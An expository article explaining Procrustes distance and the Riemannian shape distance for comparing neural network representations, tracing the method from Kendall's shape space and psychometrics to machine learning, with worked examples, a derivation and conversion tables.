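# Procrustes distance and Kendall's shape space for comparing neural network representations

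## How can the inner activity of two networks be compared?

Procrustes distance and the Riemannian shape distance measure how differently two artificial neural networks respond, internally, to the same inputs. Both treat a network's responses as a cloud of points, one point per input, and measure the difference that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one cloud onto the other. Both ignore the clouds' positions, and the Riemannian distance also ignores their sizes. The mathematics comes from statistical shape analysis, which compares forms by the positions of marked points on them, and draws on the statistician David Kendall's work on spaces whose points are shapes. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) applied it to artificial and biological neural networks so that researchers could survey large collections of them.

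Networks with similar outputs can have quite dissimilar inner activity, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Anyone who wants to know how a network reaches its answers therefore has to compare inner activity. This is harder than comparing outputs because inner activity has no ready-made correspondence between networks, whereas a classifier's output for "cat" means cat in every network.

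### From activity to a table

A neural network processes an input in layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. When an image classifier processes a photograph, a layer with N neurons therefore produces a list of N activations. Stacking the lists for M inputs as rows gives an M × N table called the representation matrix. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all M inputs. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) ran 10,000 test photographs through each of their networks, so their matrices have 10,000 rows.

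Comparing language models also requires choosing how to represent each text as a single row, because a layer produces a list of activations for every token (a word or fragment of a word). Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, keep only the list at the final token, the only position where the activations can depend on the whole prompt. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), a study of translation models, instead averages the activations over the tokens.

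Two matrices may differ in their number of columns, since networks differ in width. Their rows must match, so row 17 in both must be the response to the same input. Nothing else links the two matrices, and without this pairing the comparison is meaningless. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, two layers of one model had a similarity of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which fell to 0.02 when the rows were shuffled. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use such shuffles to estimate the score two unrelated networks would get by chance.

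The "same input" need not be identical for both networks. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares pairs of language models that share no vocabulary, each trained on a single language. It matches their rows by meaning, aligning each sentence with its counterpart in the other language.

### Why subtraction fails

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have a layer of two neurons, and both receive the same three photographs.

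| Photograph | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

B is A with its two neurons listed in the opposite order. If we also swap their connections to the next layer, the two networks compute exactly the same function. Yet subtracting B's table from A's leaves the rows (3, −3), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The size of such a table is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the norm is √22, or about 4.69, which is large compared with 6.86, the norm of A's own table.

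Williams and colleagues make the same argument for networks of any size. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks that differ only in that order should count as identical, but the raw difference between their matrices is nonzero except in special cases. Anyone designing a measure therefore has to decide first which differences to ignore. The measure will treat equivalent networks as different if it ignores too few differences, and it will fail to distinguish networks that do differ if it ignores too many.

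### The working parts

Most measures begin by centering the data, subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. A's neurons average 3 and 2, so its centered rows are (2, 0) for the cat, (−1, 1) for the dog and (−1, −1) for the car. The three points now average to the origin. Centering removes constant offsets because they don't help distinguish a cat from a car. If neuron 1 had been higher by 10 for every photograph, the centered table would be the same.

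The Frobenius norm of a centered table measures the size of its cloud. For A it is √8, about 2.83, and dividing every entry by that number would give a cloud of size 1. B's centered rows are (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and its cloud has the same size. The swapped neurons are still a problem after centering, because the distance between the two centered tables is still 4. The products of their matching entries add up to 0, so the tables are geometrically at right angles. This comparison therefore finds no similarity between two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons.

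Matching the two clouds still requires an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. It moves the cloud as a rigid body, so the cat and the dog in A stay √10 (about 3.16) apart. A quarter turn takes A's cat from (2, 0) to (0, 2), its position in B, but puts the dog where B has the car and the car where B has the dog. Because the points are labelled, this is not a match. Only the reflection that exchanges the two coordinates takes all three points to their positions in B. Reordering neurons can thus amount to a reflection, which is why *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) allows reflections, although traditional shape theory does not.

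Orthogonal transformations include far more than reorderings, since a rotation can mix every neuron with every other. One reason to ignore rotations as well is that, as *Measured or Real?* (2026) notes, rotating a network's last layer of features and applying the opposite rotation to the output weights leaves the outputs unchanged. Whether this justifies ignoring every rotation is disputed.

Finding the best rotation requires singular value decomposition. It splits any matrix into three steps: a rotation or reflection, a stretch by some factor along each axis, and a second rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are the singular values. For A's centered table they are √6 and √2, about 2.45 and 1.41, and they describe how far the cloud spreads along its longest direction and along the direction at right angles to it. Their sum, 3.86, is the nuclear norm. (The Frobenius norm comes from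 the same numbers: the square root of 6 + 2.)

The nuclear norm is applied to a table of overlaps between the two networks. Each entry pairs one neuron from A with one from B and is the sum, over all photographs, of the products of their centered activations. Here the table is two-by-two, with rows (0, 6) and (2, 0). Its diagonal, which pairs neuron 1 with neuron 1 and neuron 2 with neuron 2, sums to 0, which again gives the right angle. Its singular values are 6 and 2, so its nuclear norm is 8, the largest overlap that any orthogonal transformation of B can produce. Two clouds of size √8 cannot have an overlap greater than 8, so the match is perfect.

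There is also a way to avoid the search for a rotation altogether. Instead of comparing neurons across networks, compare inputs within each network. The kernel matrix holds, for each pair of inputs, the inner product of their centered rows: multiply the two rows entry by entry and add. For A it is

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Dog | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | −2 | 0 | 2 |

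and for B it is exactly the same. Neurons no longer appear in the table, so their order cannot matter, and neither can any rotation or reflection. The distances between points are still there. For the cat and the dog, 4 + 2 − 2 × (−2) gives 10, the square of the distance found above.

### Two families of measures

Harvey and colleagues use this distinction to sort most existing measures into two families. Measures in one family fit a map from one network's neurons to the other's and score how well the map works. They differ mainly in which maps they allow.

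Linear regression predicts the activity of each neuron in one network as a weighted sum of the activities of the neurons in the other, and the score measures how accurate the prediction is. The score can depend on which network predicts the other. For example, a layer of a hundred neurons may predict a layer of two perfectly while the reverse prediction fails.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two networks symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then repeats this for further pairs of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and usually averages the correlations. The result is unchanged by any invertible linear map of the neurons, even one that stretches some directions and squeezes others.

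Procrustes distance aligns two representations using only orthogonal transformations, then takes the Frobenius norm of the remaining difference. The Riemannian shape distance uses the same alignment but expresses the difference as an angle.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) orders several measures by how much freedom they give the map between layers. Regression allows the most, Procrustes allows less, and soft matching allows the least. Soft matching pairs individual neurons, and it can divide one neuron's match among several when the layers differ in width.

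The other family of methods compares tables of similarity between inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, measures how much each network's responses to every pair of inputs differ, then correlates the two networks' tables. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, computes the cosine of the angle between the two networks' kernel matrices. A value of 1 means that the geometries are the same up to size. Most of the recent studies described below use CKA.

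Klabunde and colleagues also describe measures that fit neither family. Some count how many of each input's nearest neighbors are the same in both networks, and others measure the topology of the cloud.

### What researchers use the comparisons for

Much of the demand for such comparisons comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. An explanation of one network is more useful if it also applies to others, so a basic question is whether separate training runs arrive at the same solution. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined nine runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. The runs differed in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. McCann used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of more readable features. When applied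 to a different run from the one it came from, the autoencoder reconstructed the activity worse than a constant guess. After a single Procrustes rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it performed almost as well as on its original run. This suggests that the runs found much the same solution in different coordinates, though these are very small models, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds above 10 billion parameters.

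Networks can reach the same accuracy while their inner activity still differs. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories received the same further training, and afterwards their accuracies matched in 16 of 20 pairs. In those pairs, a score for the remaining difference in inner activity averaged 0.139, well above zero, and the paired networks still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions. The course of training can also make networks' inner activity more similar. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that, across 30 seeds, language models first trained on part of an artificial grammar had more similar attention layers, by CKA, than models trained on the whole grammar from the start.

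The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues found that the evidence for this depends on the measure. Once they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry vanished, but the similarity in which inputs are neighbors remained.

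Researchers also want to know what changes inside a model during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular task. The neurons before and after fine-tuning correspond at first, but may not after further training. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared four language models before and after fine-tuning in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They then estimated which components task performance depended on. The layers that had changed most were often not the ones that mattered most, so a large distance indicates change but does not reliably show importance.

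*One Model to Translate Them All?* shows how specific such changes can be. It compares models fine-tuned to translate from English into different Indian languages. The CKA between their representations of the English source text often stayed above 0.95 even at layer 36, while for the target text it sometimes fell below 0.20.

A third use is finding which layers of two models correspond. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compares a smaller and a larger Llama 2 model using CKA and finds that the most similar layers pair up almost in order, from shallow to deep. When the models differ in depth, one layer may correspond to several layers in the other model. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025), single layers of a shallower language model match runs of consecutive layers in a deeper one.

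The correspondence has practical value because many tools work only at a given layer of a given model, such as a probe that detects when a model is about to answer wrongly, or a steering vector, which is a direction added to the activations to change behavior. To move such tools from one model to another, Sudakov and colleagues trained maps between the layers of seven language models, covering all 42 ordered pairs. The maps roughly preserved the order of depth, but each layer drew on a band of layers in the other model, and restricting it to one layer made the results worse. Setting the layer weights directly from CKA scores did worse on every retrieval test than pairing layers at the same relative depth, perhaps because neighboring layers tend to have similar scores and the weights then blur them together.

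## What is shape space, and how did it get from anatomy to neural networks?

Biologists compared sets of labeled points long before anyone did this with neural networks. To find out whether male and female gorillas have differently shaped skulls, an anatomist marks the same points on every skull, such as the corners of the eye sockets, and records their coordinates. These points are called landmarks, and the measurement of biological form is called morphometrics. A difference in coordinates doesn't necessarily mean a difference in shape, because the coordinates also depend on each skull's position, orientation and size.

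The field has since spread beyond skulls. *Learning the Geometry of Data* (Choi, Dao Duc and colleagues, 2026) lists work on fruit fly wings, teeth, brain scans, cancer cells and ancient handwriting.

### The Procrustes problem

The idea of rotating one table of numbers onto another came from psychology. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. The analysis produces a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and each entry gives the strength of the link between that test and that factor. A rotated set of factors can explain the scores equally well, so two studies of the same tests may produce tables that look different but match after a rotation. The tables for networks A and B above were related in the same way, with photographs in place of tests and neurons in place of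 factors.

In 1962 the psychologists Hurley and Cattell named a computer program Procrustes. The program transformed one such table to bring it closer to one the researcher had hypothesized. In Greek myth, Procrustes made travelers fit his bed by stretching them or cutting off their legs. The name was partly a warning, because a transformation with enough freedom can make almost any data fit almost any hypothesis.

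Given tables A and B, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal transformation T that brings AT as close as possible to B, measured by the sum of squared differences. Orthogonal transformations rotate and reflect the data without stretching it. Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966. Unlike an earlier solution, it also worked when some columns of a table were redundant, which later became common in comparisons of networks of unequal width. Gower (1975), in *Generalized procrustes analysis*, extended the method from two configurations to any number by moving, rotating, reflecting and scaling each one to fit their common average. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, describes how a tool of factor analysis became a popular method of shape analysis.

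### Kendall's definition of shape

A Procrustes fit aligns particular objects. David Kendall treated shapes as points in a space and studied the geometry of that space. He introduced this idea in *The Diffusion of Shape* (Kendall, 1977), a three-page note about the shape that particles form as they move at random. Wilfrid Kendall, in later work on the same problem, describes shape as the aspects of a configuration that don't depend on its location, orientation or size.

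The 1977 note reported that the shape also wanders at random if the speed of the clock is suitably adjusted. It moves through a curved space familiar to geometers but not to most statisticians. Few statisticians saw a use for it. Kendall kept giving talks on the theory, often with examples from archaeology, and published the full details in 1984.

One of those examples concerned ley lines, the straight lines along which ancient people supposedly placed their monuments. Any large set of standing stones will contain some triples that nearly line up. To judge whether there are more than chance would produce, one has to know how often three random points form a nearly flat triangle, which is a question about the space of all triangles.

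### Building the space

Kendall's construction removes position, size and rotation one at a time, and the course notes *Shape Space and Distances* count the degrees of freedom each step removes. The construction starts with M landmarks in N dimensions, recorded as a table of M × N numbers. A triangle in the plane has three landmarks with two coordinates each, so six numbers describe it.

The first step, centering, sets the average of each coordinate to zero. This removes N of the numbers, leaving four for the triangle.

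Next comes size. Dividing the centered table by its Frobenius norm, which anatomists call centroid size, uses up one more. The result is a pre-shape, a term that Kendall coined in 1984 because rotation still has to go. All pre-shapes lie at distance 1 from the origin, so together they form a sphere with N(M − 1) − 1 dimensions. For triangles this is a three-dimensional sphere, the surface of a ball in four dimensions. (If all the landmarks coincide there is no size to divide by, and the construction leaves that case out.)

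Rotation needs different treatment because there is no natural orientation to subtract. Turning a triangle through a full circle moves its pre-shape around a closed loop on the sphere, and every point on the loop is the same triangle facing a different way. Kendall treated the whole loop as one object, the shape, and shape space is the space in which each loop is a single point. In *Learning from Landmarks, Curves, Surfaces, and Shapes in Geomstats*, Pereira, Le Brigant and colleagues (2024) build the same structure into a software package, where a triangle's shape is the set of all triangles obtained by rotating it.

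The distance between two shapes is the shortest distance between their loops, measured along the surface of the pre-shape sphere. Because the sphere has radius 1, this distance equals the angle between the closest pre-shapes on the two loops. This is the original form of the Riemannian shape distance, which does not allow reflections.

In N dimensions a rotation has N(N − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each pair of axes. Subtracting them as well gives the dimension of shape space:

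N(M − 1) − 1 − N(N − 1)/2

For triangles this is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The formula requires M − 1 ≥ N, so that there are enough landmarks for the centered cloud to extend in all N directions. When there are far more coordinates than landmarks, many rotations affect only directions that the cloud does not occupy, so they leave it unchanged and should not be subtracted. For three landmarks in ten dimensions, the formula gives −26, but the correct dimension is still 2, because three points lie in a plane however many coordinates they have.

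### The sphere of triangles

The two-dimensional space of triangles is an ordinary sphere with a radius of 1/2. Turning one triangle by 180 degrees reverses the sign of its overlap with another, so the overlap is never negative after the best rotation. The largest distance between two triangles is therefore an angle of 90 degrees, or π/2. Opposite points on a sphere of radius r are πr apart, so r is 1/2.

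The north pole of this sphere is the equilateral triangle whose corners run counterclockwise in the order 1, 2, 3, and the south pole is the one whose corners run clockwise. Flat triangles, with all three corners on a line, lie along the equator. A triangle's height above the equator is proportional to its area after rescaling to size 1, and its mirror image lies at the same longitude and the opposite latitude.

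If the positions of three standing stones are drawn independently from the same round, bell-shaped distribution, the shape of their triangle is equally likely to land anywhere on the globe. The chance of a nearly flat triangle is therefore the share of the globe's surface that lies close to the equator. The band within one degree of the equator covers about 1.7% of the surface.

The responses of networks A and B also form triangles, since each network responded to three photographs with two neurons. A's centered triangle has size √8 and area 3, so rescaling it to size 1 reduces the area to 3/8. Among triangles of size 1, the equilateral one has the largest area, √3/4, or about 0.433. The ratio of the two areas is 0.866, the sine of 60 degrees, so A lies at 60 degrees north. B is its mirror image and lies at 60 degrees south on the same meridian. The path between them covers 120 degrees of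 a circle with radius 1/2, so its length is π/3.

The table of overlaps gives the same result. Its singular values, 6 and 2, add up to the maximum overlap of 8 only if reflections are allowed. With rotations alone, the smaller value is subtracted here, so the best overlap is 6 − 2 = 4, half the maximum. The angle whose cosine is 1/2 is 60 degrees, or π/3.

In Kendall's original space, two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons are two thirds of the maximum distance apart. Allowing reflections folds the southern hemisphere onto the northern one, which makes A and B the same point.

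### From skulls to networks

Carrying the method over to networks requires a dictionary.

| Anatomy | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Specimen | Network, or one of its layers |
| Landmark | Response to one of the shared inputs |
| Spatial coordinate | Neuron |
| Size of the specimen | Overall size of the centered responses |

The landmarks in a neural network are its responses to individual inputs, not its neurons, because a landmark needs a known counterpart in every specimen. The tip of the nose has one, and so does the response to photograph 17, but neuron 17 in one network has no particular counterpart in another. Neurons correspond to the axes of the anatomist's coordinate system, whose directions relative to the skull depend on how it was placed for measurement.

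The most obvious change is the number of dimensions. A skull with 20 landmarks in three dimensions is a point in a 53-dimensional shape space. The responses of a layer of 512 neurons to 10,000 photographs are a point in a shape space with 4,988,671 dimensions. The rotation alone has 130,816 degrees of freedom, compared with three for a skull. For shapes in the plane, statisticians can write each landmark as a complex number, then rotate and rescale the shape with one multiplication. That shortcut is unavailable with 512 neurons, so the general solution from psychometrics is needed.

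Networks also often differ in width, so their point clouds can have different numbers of dimensions, whereas skulls always have three. Williams and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's neurons with a smaller number of directions along which its cloud spreads most and discards the variation in other directions. The other is to pad the narrower table with columns of zeros, which is like adding neurons that never respond and leaves every distance between points unchanged.

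Allowing reflections was a smaller change. Standard shape theory treats mirror images, such as left and right hands, as different shapes, but *Shape Space and Distances* already uses the term "reflection shape" for what remains when they are treated as the same. The choice also matters less when there is a spare dimension. A cardboard triangle that can't be matched to its mirror image by sliding it around a table can be matched by turning it over. Similarly, adding one silent neuron to both A and B would let a rotation align them without a reflection.

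Researchers in both fields can choose whether to count differences in size. Anatomists who count them call what they compare size-and-shape, or form, and the corresponding measure for networks is the Procrustes distance. If network B's responses were exactly twice network A's, the Procrustes distance between them would be √8, while the Riemannian distance would be zero.

### How the method reached machine learning

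Neuroscientists were using a version of this dictionary by 2011. James Haxby and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people who watched the same film, then used Procrustes rotations to bring the recordings into a common space, a method called hyperalignment. The landmarks were moments of the film, and the coordinates were the small volumes of brain tissue that the scanner measured.

In machine learning, rotations first proved useful for translating words. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Training separately on English and Italian text produces two sets of word vectors whose axes are unrelated. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (Smith, Turban and colleagues, 2017) compares this to two cartographers who map England without a compass and produce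 maps that agree except for an unknown rotation. To find the rotation between the two languages, Smith and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of words from a dictionary as landmarks.

Earlier work had fitted an unrestricted linear map from one language to the other, but Smith and colleagues argued that the map should be orthogonal. The similarity between an English and an Italian word should not depend on which of the two is mapped, so the map from Italian to English must be the transpose of the map from English to Italian (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). A word mapped to Italian and back should also end up where it started, so the transpose must undo the map, which is the definition of an orthogonal transformation.

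The argument assumes that the two clouds have the same geometry, which is at best approximately true of two languages. On 1,500 English test words, the rotation ranked a correct Italian word first 36.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the unrestricted map and 36.1% for CCA, though CCA was slightly ahead when any correct answer among the top ten counted. The rotation did far better than the unrestricted map with poor landmarks. When Smith and colleagues replaced the dictionary with words spelled alike in both languages, such as "London" and "DNA", the unrestricted map found the right word 1% of the time. Their own method, which combined the rotation with a better way of choosing among candidate words, found it 40% of the time, down from 43% with the proper dictionary.

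Two years later, the same mathematics nearly became a standard measure of network similarity. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that such a measure should ignore rotations, reflections and overall size, but not linear maps in general. The Riemannian shape distance has exactly these properties. They proposed CKA, which has them too, and discussed the Procrustes problem only in an appendix on other methods. There they derived the largest overlap that a rotation can achieve and noted that it closely resembles the quantity inside CKA. They also wrote that Smith and colleagues had shown the rotation to outperform CCA, which is generous given the near tie. They did not include a Procrustes measure in their own tests.

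In 2021 two groups took up Procrustes distance, which the 2019 paper had left in an appendix. One group included Alex Williams and Kornblith. Williams and colleagues found that the existing measures, which researchers mostly used to judge which of a few pairs was more alike, lacked the properties of a proper distance. Their framework follows Kendall's method but lets the researcher choose how to preprocess the responses and then which transformations to ignore.

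The allowed transformations must preserve distances and form a group, meaning that applying two of them in succession gives another allowed transformation and that each can be reversed. These conditions ensure that aligning A to B gives the same distance as aligning B to A. Allowing all orthogonal transformations yields the two shape distances, while allowing only reorderings yields a stricter distance that matches neurons one to one. Rescaling the cloud to spread equally in every direction before searching for a rotation yields a measure related to CCA. Williams and colleagues tried the framework on recordings from the visual cortex of mice and on a database of about 432,000 artificial networks.

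The other group, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), came to the distance by testing which measures respond to the changes in a network that affect what it can do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, they included Procrustes as a classical baseline, and it performed consistently well, whereas CKA and CCA each had marked weaknesses. They also observed that Procrustes had received little attention. The 2017 and 2018 papers that introduced two popular variants of CCA had not mentioned it.

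The two groups use the name "Procrustes distance" for slightly different quantities. Ding and colleagues rescale both clouds to size 1 and report the squared distance, which runs from 0 to 2. Williams and colleagues define one distance that keeps size and another that is an angle, and *Shape Space and Distances* uses the name for the angle. Values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. However, the angle θ and the squared distance of Ding and colleagues always rank pairs of networks in the same order, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ.

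## How are the distances calculated?

One singular value decomposition gives the best orthogonal transformation exactly, without trial and error, even in hundreds of dimensions. Both shape distances can then be calculated from the decomposition with a little arithmetic.

### Deriving the solution

Let X and Y be the centered representation matrices of two networks, each with M rows and N columns, and let Q be an orthogonal transformation of Y's neurons. The aim is to make ‖X − YQ‖, the Frobenius norm of the difference, as small as possible. Squaring it doesn't change which Q is best, and the square expands like that of any difference:

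‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖YQ‖² − 2 Tr(XᵀYQ)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a square table's diagonal. Here it equals the overlap between X and YQ, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The first term doesn't contain Q, and the second doesn't depend on it because turning a cloud leaves its size unchanged, so ‖YQ‖ always equals ‖Y‖. The Q that maximizes the overlap therefore gives the closest fit.

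XᵀY is the table of overlaps between individual neurons, which for networks A and B had the rows (0, 6) and (2, 0). Singular value decomposition writes it as USVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal, and S has the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rest of the proof appears in the *Supplementary Information* to the 2021 paper by Williams and colleagues, who credit the result to Schönemann. A trace stays the same when the first matrix in a product moves to the end, so

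Tr(XᵀYQ) = Tr(USVᵀQ) = Tr(SVᵀQU) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + … + σ_N z_NN

where z₁₁, z₂₂ and so on are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQU. As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is itself orthogonal. Each of its columns therefore has length 1, and no entry can be greater than 1. Since singular values are never negative, the sum is largest when every diagonal entry of Z is exactly 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving VᵀQU = I gives Q = VUᵀ. The overlap is then σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N, the nuclear norm of XᵀY, written ‖XᵀY‖∗.

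Putting this into the expansion gives the Procrustes distance P:

P² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The Riemannian shape distance θ is the smallest angle between the two clouds. The cosine of an angle between tables is their overlap divided by the product of their sizes. The sizes are fixed, so the same Q gives the smallest angle:

θ = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

If a singular value is zero, its term in the sum is zero whatever the matching entry of Z is, so several choices of Q are optimal. This happens whenever a layer has redundant neurons, or more neurons than there are inputs. All the optimal choices of Q give the same distance, but the alignment is partly arbitrary, which matters to anyone studying the aligned clouds themselves.

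### The algorithm

1. Run the same M inputs through both networks and record the activations as X and Y, with matching rows.
2. Subtract from each column its mean.
3. Compute the sizes ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖.
4. Multiply to get XᵀY.
5. Compute the singular values of XᵀY and add them up.
6. Put the sum and the two sizes into the formula for P or θ.
7. To see the aligned clouds as well, compute Q = VUᵀ and compare X with YQ.

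Only the singular values are needed to calculate the distances, so a program can skip computing U and V unless it goes on to step 7. Rounding errors can push the ratio in the formula for θ slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined, so the program should cap it at 1. The arccosine is also very steep near 1, so an error of 10⁻⁷ in the ratio, typical of single-precision arithmetic, can give two identical networks an angle of about 0.0004 instead of zero.

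### An example with four inputs

Suppose two layers of two neurons each respond to four inputs as follows.

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

X's four points form a square standing on one corner, and Y's form a diamond twice as tall as it is wide. Every column already has mean zero, so centering changes nothing. The squared sizes are ‖X‖² = 4 and ‖Y‖² = 10.

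XᵀY has the rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0). Its diagonal sums to zero, so without any rotation the squared distance would be 4 + 10 − 0 = 14. Each row and each column of this table has only one nonzero entry, so the singular values are simply the magnitudes of those entries, 4 and 2. Their sum is 6, which gives

P² = 4 + 10 − 2 × 6 = 2, so P ≈ 1.414

cos θ = 6/√40 ≈ 0.949, so θ ≈ 0.322 radians, or 18.4 degrees

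To check this, we can take U as the identity matrix and Vᵀ as the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Then Q = VUᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. It moves Y's points to (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Inputs 3 and 4 match X exactly, while inputs 1 and 2 each lie one unit too far out, so the squared distances sum to 1² + 1² = 2. Because Q includes no reflection, Kendall's original definition gives the same angle.

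The correct order is Q = VUᵀ, as in the proof of the lemma in the *Supplementary Information*, although the lemma itself has UVᵀ. In this example, UVᵀ is a quarter turn in the opposite direction and gives a squared distance of 26, much larger than with no rotation.

Much of the Procrustes distance here comes from size. Rearranging the formulas separates the two parts:

P² = (‖X‖ − ‖Y‖)² + 2‖X‖‖Y‖(1 − cos θ)

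The first part is 1.35 and the second is 0.65, so the difference in size accounts for about two thirds of the squared distance. Rescaling also changes which inputs differ most. Once both clouds have size 1, X's points all lie 0.5 from the center, while Y's lie at 0.632 for inputs 1 and 2 and at 0.316 for inputs 3 and 4. Inputs 3 and 4, which matched perfectly before, now have the larger mismatch.

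### Names and conversions

Statisticians measure the distance between two pre-shapes in several ways. The Riemannian distance θ is measured along the surface of the pre-shape sphere. The partial Procrustes distance is the length of the straight line through the inside of the sphere, which is shorter and equals 2 sin(θ/2).

The full Procrustes distance also allows one of the clouds to shrink for a better fit. If it shrinks to β times its size, the squared distance becomes 1 + β² − 2β cos θ. This is smallest when β = cos θ, which leaves 1 − cos²θ, so the distance is sin θ. In the example, the best β is 0.949. *Shape Space and Distances* gives all three formulas and recommends the full distance as the most natural for statistics.

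Ding and colleagues use the square of the partial distance, and the Python library SciPy has a function that returns the square of the full distance under the name "disparity". Other authors report cos θ as a similarity score, which Harvey and colleagues proved equal to the normalized Bures similarity, a known measure on kernel matrices. The table gives every version for the four-input example.

| Quantity | Formula | Range | Example |
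|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance, size kept | P | 0 upward | 1.414 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, size kept | P² | 0 upward | 2 |
| Riemannian shape distance | θ | 0 to π/2 (about 1.571) | 0.322 |
| Partial Procrustes distance | 2 sin(θ/2) | 0 to √2 (about 1.414) | 0.320 |
| Squared partial distance, as in Ding and colleagues | 2 − 2 cos θ | 0 to 2 | 0.103 |
| Full Procrustes distance | sin θ | 0 to 1 | 0.316 |
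| Squared full distance, or disparity, as in SciPy | sin²θ | 0 to 1 | 0.100 |
| Similarity score | cos θ | 0 to 1, where 1 means the same shape | 0.949 |

The angle, the partial distance and the full distance are nearly equal for similar networks, as the example shows, and differ noticeably only when the networks are far apart. Whether a paper squares the distance matters much more, since a reported value of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 5.7 degrees if the distance is not squared and about 18 degrees if it is.

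All the versions that ignore size can be converted into one another. For example, a partial distance d corresponds to the angle arccos(1 − d²/2). Converting P to an angle also requires the sizes of both clouds, which papers don't always report.

The layout of the matrices is another source of error. Ding and colleagues store each layer with its neurons as rows and its inputs as columns, the reverse of the convention used here. With their matrices A and B, the table of overlaps between neurons is ABᵀ, but their formula prints the nuclear norm of AᵀB. That product pairs inputs with inputs, depends on the order of the neurons, and doesn't exist when the layers differ in width. The four-input example would not expose the mistake, because both products happen to have a nuclear norm of 6. Networks A and B would. For them the correct product gives 8 and a distance of zero, while the wrong one gives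 6.93 and a squared distance of 2.14 before rescaling. (Ding and colleagues also describe subtracting the mean of each column, which in their layout would average over neurons instead of inputs.)

### Layers of different widths

In the derivation, X and Y had the same number of columns. When they don't, researchers can pad the narrower matrix with zeros or reduce the wider one by principal component analysis, but Harvey and colleagues pointed out that neither is necessary. If X has 512 columns and Y has 768, XᵀY is a 512 × 768 table, which still has singular values, so both formulas work unchanged. Padding gives the same result, since columns of zeros add only zeros to the list of singular values.

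The distance can also be calculated between X from the example and a layer W with a single neuron, whose responses to the four inputs are 1, −1, 0 and 0. XᵀW is a column with entries 2 and 0, so its only singular value is 2. The squared sizes of X and W are 4 and 2, so P² = 4 + 2 − 2·2 = 2 and cos θ = 2/√8, which makes θ 45 degrees. The squared distance is also 2 if we add a second neuron to W whose responses are all 0 and subtract W from X, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for inputs 3 and 4 and zeros for the other two.

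Padding the narrower layer counts the wider layer's extra dimension as a difference between the networks. Reducing the wider layer instead can give a different answer, because it discards part of the cloud. If a program reduced X to the one component that separates inputs 1 and 2, X would become identical to W, and the 45-degree distance between them would fall to zero.

### The cost of large layers

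Williams and colleagues report that, for M inputs and N neurons, the number of operations grows as O(MN² + N³). The first term comes from computing XᵀY and the second from decomposing it. With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons, MN² is about 2.6 billion and N³ about 134 million, which is a small job for a modern laptop.

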